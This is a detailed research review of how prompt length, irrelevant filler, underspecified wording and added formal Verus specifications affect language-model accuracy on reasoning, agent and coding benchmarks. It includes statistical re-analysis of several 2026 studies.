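Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the test on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B and also found losses of 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. But Liu argues that hiding tokens is not a fair way to measure the effect of length. In a simpler task, the model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a prompt of 32,000 tokens. When the rest of the prompt was neutral text (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code at least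 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same text, it gave the right code only about half the time. The code was equally far from the question in both cases, so the loss came from the empty gap, which never occurs in training.

Blank space, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, may be no better as a control. On MMLU, the same small Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text filling the prompt to 4,096 tokens, 53.9% with hidden tokens, and 36.0% with blank space.

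These objections limit the original finding but don't refute it. Small models can lose a lot of accuracy when the added text contains no information, but it isn't clear how much they would lose with ordinary, harmless text of the same length. Liu's long neutral prompts tested only lookup, which Du and colleagues had also found to be fairly robust, and the MMLU test with neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens. Neither group ran the hidden-token test on a large or recent model.

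In tests of newer models on long prompts of ordinary text, the position of the problem affected accuracy more than the length of the prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed GSM8K problems among other worked problems. With 64,000 tokens of worked problems before the target problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro solved all 50 test problems, GLM-5.1 solved 96%, and Kimi-K2.6 and the older Qwen2.5 7B each solved 94%. With the target in the middle of the prompt, Qwen's score fell to zero and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's to 68%, while the other three newer models stayed within 4 points of their earlier scores.

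All four newer models lost 16 to 56 points when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt and the surrounding problems had no solutions attached. In the study's five earlier models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. In these cases, the models had apparently solved the wrong problem rather than failed to reason in a long prompt. Adding a copy of the target problem at the end of 8,000-token prompts brought all nine models within 4 points of their end-position scores.

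### Reciting the evidence in a new prompt

If a model can still find the facts in a long prompt but uses them badly, moving the facts to a short prompt may help. Du and colleagues first ask the model to copy out the relevant information. The model then solves the problem from a new prompt that contains only this copy and the question.

With essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% at 26,250 tokens, a gain of 31.2 points. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so some of the gain comes from something other than shortening. The researchers tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a collection of long-context tests, that require finding the relevant documents among many. The gain on the harder task was at most 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On the easier one it was between 0 and 2.6 points. The first step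 also removes irrelevant documents from these prompts, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

The method depends on an accurate copy because the second prompt can't recover a fact the copy leaves out. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models because the models' failures to find the right documents lowered the scores. They also didn't test the method on code. A function's description is easy to copy, but the facts needed to change a large program may be spread over many files.

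### Shorter reasoning in longer prompts

Reasoning made models more stable in the pseudo-word experiment, so it matters whether added text also causes them to reason less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that it does. They compared four conditions:

- the problem alone
- the problem after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data
- the problem as the second message in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem
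- two independent problems in one prompt, both to be solved

They tested five models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The table compares the first two conditions.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the plays | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
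| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

With 400 problems, Gemini's loss of 2.5 points could be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120b's loss of 9.8 points is very unlikely to be. The paper's text gives larger accuracy losses for some models, up to 15%, but those figures match the condition with two problems, in which the model also has twice as much to do. Mathematical lemmas had about the same effect as Shakespeare on the two models tested with both.

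Less reasoning did not always mean lower accuracy. Gemini had the largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, on GPQA after an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less after the plays and lost 20.7 points. In a closer test of 30 olympiad problems with 50 attempts each, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard problems. A model can safely skip a second check of an easy answer, but skipping it on a hard problem may leave an error uncorrected.

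When text is added to the prompt, the models mostly cut the reasoning that follows their first answer. On a set of mathematics problems, adding the plays shortened the part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. To test whether the added text caused this directly, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. With no added text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of the plays before the same reasoning, it did so in 46% of cases, and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often.

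Making the models reason for longer helped only partly. The researchers took the reasoning that Gemma had produced with the plays in its prompt and appended an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays left in the prompt, and to 71.8% with them removed. They also trained a small Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text. It then reasoned for about as long with 32,000 tokens of the plays as without them, but its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with them. Shorter reasoning therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The added text also seems to make the remaining reasoning less effective.

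Long irrelevant text placed before a coding task lowered accuracy only slightly. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 87% to 85% and gpt-oss-120b from 89% to 88%, although their reasoning shortened by 24% and 33%. The researchers limited these prompts to about 30,000 tokens, so this test was milder than the one in mathematics. An earlier exchange about another problem lowered the scores more, to 81% and 83%, so the amount of added text is a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy.

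When a prompt contained two programming problems, Qwen solved 78% of the problems in each position, but gpt-oss-120b solved 51% of the first problems and 86% of the second. This gap could come from trouble delivering two programs in one response or extracting them from it, which Rodionov and colleagues did not investigate.

### Agents with growing context

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their results until it ends the task. Its context grows as it works, and most of the growth comes from the tools. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 tasks in which the instruction stays the same while the data it applies to grows from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In one task, the agent must collect exam dates from a course website and from emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program passes or fails each attempt by checking the final state of the files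 and databases. Each task has five versions at each length, so each model makes 75 attempts at each length.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

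In some of the failures, the agent plainly violated its instructions. One task told the agent to follow the format of an existing file and not to change its column names, but the agent wrote different names without ever opening the file. In another, the agent had to find all products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Agents also distorted values they had read correctly. For example, one noted a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

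These drops are much too large to attribute to length alone. An agent with 256,000 tokens of data has more pages to fetch, more records to combine and more chances to make a mistake, even if it remembers the instruction perfectly. Some models also had context windows smaller than the data, and for those models the test cut off the oldest text. The error in the shop example could have come from the long prompt, or equally from a failure to plan for several pages of results.

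Keeping the data out of the prompt makes a large difference. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-Max, at the two longest settings. An agent that regularly summarised its history fell from 86.7% at 128,000 tokens to 65.3% at 256,000. Another agent with the same model stored tool results as variables in a running program and printed only selected parts into its prompt. It scored 89.3% and 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. The data doubled for both agents, so more data need not cause a steep drop. But the second agent also filtered and combined records with code, which is more reliable than doing so by reading, so the shorter prompt is only one possible reason it did better.

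Newer models also do better without this help. At 256,000 tokens, MiniMax M2.1 scored 5.3% in the original test, and Lin and colleagues list 49.3% for its successor, M3, with the same basic kind of agent. However, *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that the success of three models still generally fell as length increased from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

For code, more context can also add useful information. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how well models predicted a program's output when given 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code retrieved from a project. GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the longer context, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. The pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

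In coding agents, long contexts and hard tasks tend to occur together, which makes length look more harmful than it is. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on restoring missing functions in web applications, in tasks that required increasing numbers of interdependent repairs. Contexts grew little beyond four repairs, but success continued to fall. Success also fell as the number of repairs increased among runs with contexts of similar length, so at least part of the decline came from the repairs themselves.

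## Programming problems solved more often after details were removed

If extra words in a prompt can lower accuracy, cutting words from an ordinary problem statement should sometimes raise it. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, a study from the University of Luxembourg, looked for such cases by giving ten models the original and edited versions of problems in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Eight are older open models with about 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

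A HumanEval problem statement consists of the first line of a function and a short description, 231 characters on average, while a LiveCodeBench statement has a full description, constraints, rules for input and output, and samples with explanations. GPT-5-mini wrote three edited versions of almost every problem, and the tests stayed the same. The table gives the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

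| Edit | Example | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | "sort" becomes "arrange" | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One constraint deleted | "distinct positive integers" becomes "integers" | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Formatting noise | Typing errors, missing colons | about −1 | −0.4 |

A second language model checked the edits and flagged about 15% of the deletions in LiveCodeBench as not removing exactly one requirement.

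### Repetition as protection

The researchers attribute the gap between the collections to redundancy. The parts of a LiveCodeBench statement overlap, so a model can often recover a deleted fact from what is left. One of their examples asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The edit removes the words "distinct positive". Read literally, the new problem has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But the statement still contains a sample in which n = 5 and k = 4 give 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Five 1s or a set with negative numbers could give a smaller sum, so a reader can infer from the sample that the integers must be distinct and positive.

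Redundant context works as a backup copy here, which is a good reason not to strip a prompt down to its shortest form. But the pass@1 figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Before any edit, the models solved an average of 73% of the HumanEval problems and only 24% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so on LiveCodeBench they had fewer passes to lose and many more failures that could become passes. A fairer comparison uses the share of solved problems that each edit broke and the share of failed problems that it fixed. The counts below are totals across all ten models.

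| Collection and edit | Pass to fail | Share of solved problems | Fail to pass | Share of failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, vaguer words | 195 | 16% | 79 | 18% |
| HumanEval, constraint deleted | 240 | 20% | 47 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer words | 430 | 17% | 411 | 5% |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint deleted | 387 | 15% | 294 | 4% |
| LiveCodeBench, formatting noise | 338 | 13% | 296 | 4% |

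Vaguer wording caused about the same share of previously solved problems to fail in both collections, so the richer statements gave no visible protection. The average barely changed on LiveCodeBench because a small share of the very large number of previously failed problems were now solved, which nearly offset the losses.

The last row is calculated by subtraction because the paper doesn't list the flips for formatting noise separately. Its table of test coverage counts 1,001 gains and 1,154 losses over all edits, which leaves 296 gains and 338 losses for formatting noise. Formatting noise is a useful control because typing errors remove little information. Deleting a constraint produced only 49 more losses than formatting noise did on LiveCodeBench, but lowered scores by about ten points more on HumanEval. This supports the redundancy explanation, though the deletions may also have been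 milder on LiveCodeBench. Of the 54 deletions there that turned a Claude Sonnet 4 failure into a pass, 36 removed a value range or a size limit, which usually affects how fast a program must run rather than what it should compute.

The same control casts doubt on the idea that deleting constraints helps, because formatting noise turned 296 failures into passes and deleting a constraint turned 294.

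The gains and losses also did not cancel out for every model. The researchers report 0.89 gains per loss after deletions on LiveCodeBench, but this figure is an average of ten ratios. StarCoder2 raises the average with a ratio of 2.0, though it solved only 6.8% of the problems. Dividing total gains by total losses gives 0.76. GPT-5-mini gained 65 problems and lost 105, a difference too large to attribute to chance, so the deletions harmed one of the two strongest models even on rich statements.

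### A road problem with a misleading bound

The paper's main example of a helpful deletion is a problem about N cities linked by roads, with exactly one route between any two cities. The program must find the length of the shortest journey that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere. In the problem statement, each road length C_i is between 1 and 10^9, and a note beside a sample reads "Beware overflow."

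en_translator, in *E - Tree and Hamilton Path 2*, the official solution on the contest site AtCoder, proves the right formula:

1. A round trip through every city has to use each road at least twice, so its shortest length is twice the total road length.
2. A one-way journey saves the trip back from the last city to the first.
3. The most it can save is the distance between the two cities that are furthest apart, which is called the diameter.
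4. The answer is therefore twice the total minus the diameter.

In the sample, the roads total 9 and the diameter is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full statement, the model's program subtracted the longest single road, which has length 4, instead of the diameter, and returned 18 − 4 = 14. When the edit removed the bound on C_i, the model wrote a program that finds the diameter with two searches, and that program passed.

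The Luxembourg researchers think the bound and the overflow note together steered the model towards the largest road length, and removing the bound removed the cue. This explanation is possible, but the details fit it poorly. The overflow note stayed in the prompt after the edit, and the programs were in Python, whose integers don't overflow. The paper also describes the wrong formula as correct for star-shaped maps, where every road leads to one central city. A star with roads of 2, 3 and 4 matches all the figures in the sample, and its diameter is 3 + 4 = 7, so the formula fails there too. It works only when there are two cities. The model ran once on each prompt, and a second run of the original prompt might also have passed.

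### Cues that trigger a memorised solution

The researchers then read the 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 failed in the original version but passed after a deletion, and assigned a cause to each.

In 21 cases (39%), they concluded that a constraint line had led the model to write code that misread the input, although the algorithm was correct. For example, after a line such as 1 ≤ nums[i] ≤ 10^5, which is typical of the contest site LeetCode, the model's code split the input at spaces when the tests supplied a list in brackets. In another 19 (35%), they blamed the constraint for a wrong algorithm, as in the road problem. For example, a note that a number M is prime led the model to use a technique that works with primes but did not suit the problem. In nine more (17%), a size limit seemed to push the model towards a faster method, which it then implemented incorrectly. They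 found no link in four cases and attributed the last one to a familiar but unsuitable template.

They did the same for 52 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only when the wording was vaguer. New variable names and more general nouns accounted for 14 cases each. In one problem, a traveller holds some currency in each of several countries, can exchange each currency only for the next country's, and wants to end up with as much as possible of the last one. Suppose there are three currencies, the traveller has 4 units of the first and none of the others, and every exchange turns 2 units into 1. A program that works forwards turns the 4 units into 2 of the second currency and then 1 of the third. A program that works backwards tries to exchange the second currency before the traveller has any, and so ends with none of the third. Qwen wrote the backward program when the problem used the words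 "countries" and "currency", but wrote the forward one after these were changed to "entities" and "resources".

The common idea behind these causes is that a familiar word, name or bound leads the model to write a solution that was common in its training data, without checking that it fits the problem.

HumanEval, part of which is in many models' training data, provides some better evidence for such cues. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions but kept the function names, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of the problems, against 95.7% originally. When they changed the names as well, it solved 89.0%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points from the paraphrase and another 9.1 from the new names. Here the cue led to the right solution. But a function name also gives information about the task, so memory isn't the only possible reason for the drop. CodeLlama-34B did 3.6 points better with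 the new names than with the old ones.

The causes that the researchers identified by hand are much less certain. They knew which version had passed when they looked for a reason, and anyone comparing two prompts with that knowledge will usually find a word that seems to explain the difference. They didn't examine the 69 problems that Claude stopped solving after a deletion in the same way, which would have shown whether equally plausible explanations exist for the opposite result. They describe their study as exploratory and leave the causal test to future experiments.

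### How many shared gains chance would produce

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence, because a misleading phrase should mislead more than one of them. When the wording was made vaguer, 69 LiveCodeBench problems went from fail to pass in at least two models, and when text was deleted, 27 did. The paper calls these improvements consistent, but with several hundred gains spread over 1,055 problems, some problems will improve in two or more models by chance.

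To estimate how many, assume that every gain is equally likely to fall on any problem, and that the gains are independent of each other. Vaguer words produced 411 gains, so the average number per problem is λ = 411/1,055 ≈ 0.39. The Poisson formula, which describes how often rare independent events coincide, then gives:

- no gain: e^(−λ) ≈ 0.677
- exactly one gain: λe^(−λ) ≈ 0.264
- two or more: 1 − 0.677 − 0.264 ≈ 0.059

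Multiplying 0.059 by 1,055 gives about 62 problems. For deletions, λ = 294/1,055 ≈ 0.28, which gives about 34 problems. These figures are slightly too high because the formula allows one model to gain the same problem twice. Using each model's own number of gains avoids this, and the table compares the results with the paper's counts.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Vaguer words: by chance | Vaguer words: found | Deletion: by chance | Deletion: found |
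|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained in two or more models | 58 | 69 | 31 | 27 |
| Gained in three or more models | 6 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Gained in two or more, lost in none | 41 | 33 | 23 | 14 |

For deletions, there is no sign of agreement between models beyond chance. For vaguer words, 69 is about one and a half standard deviations above the 58 expected by chance, which is unremarkable. However, 15 problems had gains in three or more models, clearly more than the 6 expected.

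The assumption that gains are spread evenly across problems is wrong, which could explain this excess. Some LiveCodeBench problems are too hard for all ten models and will rarely flip, so the gains are concentrated in problems of medium difficulty. Suppose three models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, whatever its wording. Each then has a 25% chance of failing the first version and passing the second, and the chance that at least two do so is about 16%. The average in the table is 5.5%. A group of such problems would produce shared gains even if none of their wording was misleading.

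Unstable problems should also flip from pass to fail more often than average, and these do. The models had 50 such flips on the 69 problems, compared with about 28 for 69 average problems. They had 16 on the 27 problems from the deletion test, compared with about 10 for 27 average problems.

As their main evidence that unnecessary detail silently misleads models, the researchers cite the 47 problems in the last row (33 and 14) that improved in at least two models and got worse in none. But they picked these problems by their results, and chance alone would produce about 64. They also report about three gains per loss on all the consistent problems, which is hard to avoid when only problems with two or more gains are included. Selecting problems with two or more losses would have reversed the ratio.

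A few problems may still contain misleading phrases. The 15 problems with three or more gains would be the best place to look for them.

### What repeated sampling can settle

The researchers set the temperature to zero and took one answer per prompt. They say a second run would give identical results. But this setup doesn't show when the model was close to giving a different answer. In those cases, any small change to the prompt can alter the result, even if it has nothing to do with the problem.

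One of the ten models, GPT-5-mini, probably could not run at a temperature of 0.2. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted code that calls GPT-5-mini, along with an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. If the model ran at the default, some of its flips would have occurred without any edit. The paper is also inconsistent about the model's name. Its table of flips lists GPT-4o-mini, while the other tables list GPT-5-mini. The flips add up to GPT-5-mini's changes in pass@1, so "GPT-4o-mini" is most likely a mistake.

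Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled up to 25 answers per problem from three other models. They used the underspecified versions from the first paper, which Papadakis co-wrote. Their LiveCodeBench set had 182 recent problems.

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, underspecified | Pass@25, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 28.5% | 42.9% |
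| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.1% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 34.4% | 56.0% |

All three models did slightly worse with less information. As a share of what they had originally solved, they lost 7% to 10% on LiveCodeBench and 5% to 15% on HumanEval. On this measure, the advantage of rich statements is much smaller than the drops of 0.9 and 11.8 points suggest.

The last column shows how many failures disappear when a model tries again. With the original text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 more problems in every 100 when it had 25 attempts. If a model fails a problem once and then passes it once after an edit, the extra attempt could easily be the reason.

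Other failures are consistent across samples. On 18% to 32% of the original LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model, all ten sampled programs were wrong and behaved identically on the tests. If a model solved one of these problems after one line was deleted from it, chance would be a poor explanation. Richter and Papadakis don't report results for individual problems before and after the edit, so it is unknown whether this happened.

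A decisive experiment would run each problem perhaps twenty times with the suspect line and twenty times without it, then check the largest gains on separate runs, as in the pseudo-word experiment. If the bound in the road problem misleads the model, removing it might raise the success rate from 1 in 20 to 18 in 20. The rate would stay there in new samples and fall when the bound was restored. If the first result was luck, both versions would have similar success rates. Deleting an unrelated line of the same length would show whether the bound itself mattered.

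### Rewording without removing facts

If certain words cause the trouble, rewording a problem while keeping its facts may help. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Failing to Passing*, using rules that rewrite problem statements. The rules may restate or reorder the text, or spell out what it implies, but they may not add new facts. One turns "1 ≤ n ≤ 10^5" into "n is at least 1 and at most 100000", and another replaces the function's name with a neutral one. A search program evolved the rules over ten generations, mostly by keeping new versions if the model solved more training problems with them.

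On 300 separate LiveCodeBench problems, the rules fixed 23 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's 194 failures (11.9%) and 41 of Codestral-22B's 190 (21.6%). The rules evolved for Codestral also fixed 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 72 failures. In the first paper, untargeted vague wording had fixed only about 6% of Qwen's and Codestral's failures. This suggests the choice of words matters, though the two papers' baseline scores differ too much for a strict comparison.

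Some of these repairs made the statement longer. In a problem asking for a sum over all pairs of positions in a string of digits, applying the rules added a plain-language version of the goal before the formula and spelled out the limit on the string's length in words. Codestral then solved the problem, which it had failed before, so redundant text may have helped in this case.

During the search, Akli and colleagues also tried the rules on problems that the model already solved, and used a language model to tighten any rule that caused a failure. But they tested the finished rules only on problems the model had failed, so they didn't measure how many solved problems the rules would still make it fail. Vaguer wording made GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fail 11.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems they had solved. At that rate, Haiku would lose about 26 of the 228 problems it already solved, as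 many as it gained, though the tightening may have lowered the rate. Developers with tests can avoid these losses by rewording a prompt only after a failure, but without tests they can't tell which prompts to reword. The experiment also had no control with random rewording, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from these particular rules.

### Starting from too little detail

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) took the opposite approach in *More Than a Score*, beginning with almost nothing and adding detail. For their test, PartialOrderEval, GPT-4.1 wrote a long, step-by-step description of each problem from its reference solution. The researchers then shortened the description in three ways: summarising it in 10 to 200 words, keeping a random selection of paragraphs, and masking a block of sentences. The shortest prompt contained only the function's first line and any code it needed. They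 used HumanEval and two sets of 60 C++ scientific programming problems from a collection called ParEval. One of these sets requires OpenMP, a tool that splits work between processor cores.

More detail helped in nearly every case. On the OpenMP problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 48.3% with the shortest prompt, 80.0% with 200-word summaries and 96.7% with the full descriptions. It solved 66.7% with ParEval's own prompts. On HumanEval, its score rose from 28.0% with the shortest prompt to 79.9% at 50 words and 92.1% at 200, then dropped to 86.0% with the full description.

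The rise at the low end is weak evidence about the effect of added context, because a bare function name doesn't determine the correct answer. At the top end, the full descriptions came from the solutions, so they give the model an algorithm that it would otherwise have to find. The researchers also rewrote 25 ParEval descriptions on which this same Qwen model had scored below 80%, so its high final scores are partly a result of that selection. The only sign of harm from too much text is the drop on HumanEval, which was about ten problems out of 164 in a single run.

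To find out which details mattered, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the content of every summary. Nearly all summaries stated the goal, whatever their length. Longer ones more often included rules for input and output, the handling of edge cases such as empty lists, and a breakdown into steps. Success rose with these details, but also with length and everything else in the summaries. The researchers didn't separate these effects by removing one kind of detail at a time.

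Input rules are still a plausible candidate, because the largest group of Claude's supposed gains from deletion involved programs that misread their input. For those problems, stating the input format explicitly might have worked as well as deleting the bound, and would have kept a fact that the program may need.

Deleting text at random is also risky. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 86.0% with the full HumanEval descriptions but 74.7% with a random 80% of their paragraphs. It scored 79.9% with 50-word summaries, even though these were far shorter.

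## Adding a formal specification to a problem stated in words

Adding a formal specification of the same requirements to programming problems stated in words made all ten recent models tested solve fewer of them. This effect was much clearer than that of deleting constraints from problems, which gave results that were hard to tell from chance.

A formal specification describes what a program must do in a logical notation that another program can check. Its preconditions define the inputs the program must handle, and its postconditions define the correct outputs for those inputs. In Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, the programmer writes the specification beside the code with extra keywords such as "requires", "ensures" and "forall". Verus then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every allowed input.

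The example in Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* is a function that multiplies a number by eight.

| Part | In words | In Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The input is at least −16 and less than 16 | requires -16 <= x1 < 16 |
| Postcondition | The result is eight times the input | ensures x8 == 8 * x1 |

The function uses 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127. An input of 15 gives 120, but 16 would give 128, which is out of range. Verus therefore rejects the code if the precondition is missing.

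A specification can also be too weak or too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is position 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that only requires the position to hold a 20 is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it excludes this list.

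### The same problem in three forms

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each has a description in words (median length 206 words), a Verus specification and a correct Rust program. At least two experts reviewed every problem, and a Verus proof shows that each program satisfies its specification. The researchers also checked whether the specifications accepted deliberately wrong outputs, and found 60 postconditions that were too weak. The specification for one search problem, for example, accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list. A coding agent revised the weak postconditions.

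Ten models then wrote code from the description, the specification, or both. Each model wrote one program per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test within a time limit. The problems have about 246 tests on average.

| Model | Description | Specification | Both | Change from description to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 84.49% | −13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 77.24% | 80.62% | −14.8 |
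| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 89.86% | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 82.01% | 83.80% | −10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.05% | 66.80% | 73.06% | −19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.90% | 54.57% | 63.02% | −20.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50% | 43.94% | 51.59% | −30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.21% | 64.31% | 64.51% | −17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.08% | 32.50% | 36.58% | −16.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.34% | 17.10% | 22.17% | −21.2 |

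All ten models did best with the description alone and worst with the specification alone. Adding the specification to the description lowered accuracy by 16.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 960 solved problems to 811, so at least 149 problems went from pass to fail, and more if any went from fail to pass. The 95% intervals for these two conditions don't overlap for any model. The intervals don't cover variation between repeated runs, but chance alone would not produce drops this large in all ten models.

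The specification is correct, relevant and more exact than the description, so distraction by irrelevant text cannot explain the loss of accuracy. The specification is also mostly redundant, and redundant text sometimes prevents such a loss when another part of the prompt is unclear.

But adding the description to the specification raised all ten scores, by 5.3 points on average. The gain was only two problems for DeepSeek V4 Flash but 9.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

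### A request for a different kind of program

The loss from adding the specification is harder to interpret than the gain from adding the description, because adding the specification also changes the program requested. With the description alone, the prompt addresses the model as an expert in Rust and asks for a Rust program. With the specification or both texts, it addresses the model as an expert in Verus and asks for a Verus program that includes the specification.

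A model can solve the problem and still fail when it writes the answer in Verus. Verus has two number types, int and nat, which stand for whole numbers of any size and are used only for reasoning about programs. Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code* uses int in its specification functions but u64, an ordinary 64-bit type, in its executable function. Xie and colleagues report that models often copied int or nat from the specification into the executable code, which then failed to compile even when the algorithm was right. They count these as syntax errors, along with missing trigger annotations, which are hints to the prover inside a specification.

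Models make many syntax errors in Verus even without a specification to copy. When Qwen 3.6 had to write specifications from the descriptions, it got 0.4% of them right, and 99.8% of its failures were syntax errors. Adding the specification also lowered its accuracy more than any other model's.

The drop of 16.8 points combines the effect of reading a specification with the effect of writing Verus. Xie and colleagues did not include a fourth condition that would separate the two, with both texts in the prompt but a request for plain Rust.

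### Programs that compile but still fail

The paper's error analysis shows that compilation problems explain only part of the additional failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.7. With both texts, this model failed 195 problems. Of those programs, 68 had syntax errors, 85 gave a wrong output, and 42 were too slow. With the description alone, the model failed only 46 problems. Even if all 46 of those programs compiled, at least 81 of the 149 additional failures came from programs that compiled but gave a wrong output or ran out of time.

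The table gives a rough estimate of the full breakdown of the 46 failures. It applies the shares from an earlier version of the benchmark with 946 problems, where 29.0% of the model's failures with the description alone were syntax errors and 69.9% were wrong outputs.

| Claude Opus 4.7's failures | Description (estimate) | Both | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 13 | 68 | 55 |
| Wrong output | 32 | 85 | 53 |
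| Too slow | 1 | 42 | 41 |
| Total | 46 | 195 | 149 |

The slow programs are the most informative, because models wrote almost none when given the description alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that models turn the logical conditions of the specification directly into code. Suppose a problem asks for the largest rise from an earlier number in a list to a later one. A correct specification would say that no pair of positions has a larger rise than the result. A program based on this condition compares every pair, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 numbers. A faster program, which the specification does not suggest, reads the list once and remembers the smallest number so far.

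The copied specification doesn't slow the program, because Verus removes it before compilation. But the request for a Verus program could also contribute to the slowdown. Verus supports only part of Rust, and a model that tries to stay within that part may choose a simpler, slower method. All three prompts ask for code in a form that Verus can verify, but only two ask for an actual Verus program.

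Weaker models failed mainly because their programs did not compile. With the specification alone, 99.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's 679 failures were syntax errors, as were 91.1% of Qwen 3.6's. Because almost none of Gemini 3 Flash's failed programs ran, its score is weak evidence of whether it understood the specifications.

The categories show how a program failed but not why. A syntax error could come from a type copied out of the prompt or from the model's general weakness in Verus, and a wrong output could come from misreading the specification or ignoring the description. Telling these causes apart would require reading the failed programs or changing one part of the prompt at a time.

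### Starter code and faults in the specifications

Differences in starter code are an unlikely cause, because the starter code comes with the description and so is also in the prompt with both texts. That prompt also contains a second function header, in Verus notation, and a model might combine the two headers wrongly. But that mistake would probably stop the program from compiling, so it could not explain the wrong outputs and slow programs.

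A specification might also impose restrictions that the description lacks. Reviewers removed requirements that tied a specification to one method. The grader ran the programs on tests instead of using Verus to prove them correct, so a program that ignored an unnecessary restriction could still pass. But a model that obeyed one might choose a worse method, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain in the specifications.

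The difference between the models' results limits how many failures such errors can explain. When given both texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 102 problems and Claude Opus 4.7 failed 195, so Gemini solved at least 93 of the problems that Claude failed. Gemini may have ignored a bad specification in some of these cases, but Claude received the same prompt, which contained enough information to write a correct program.

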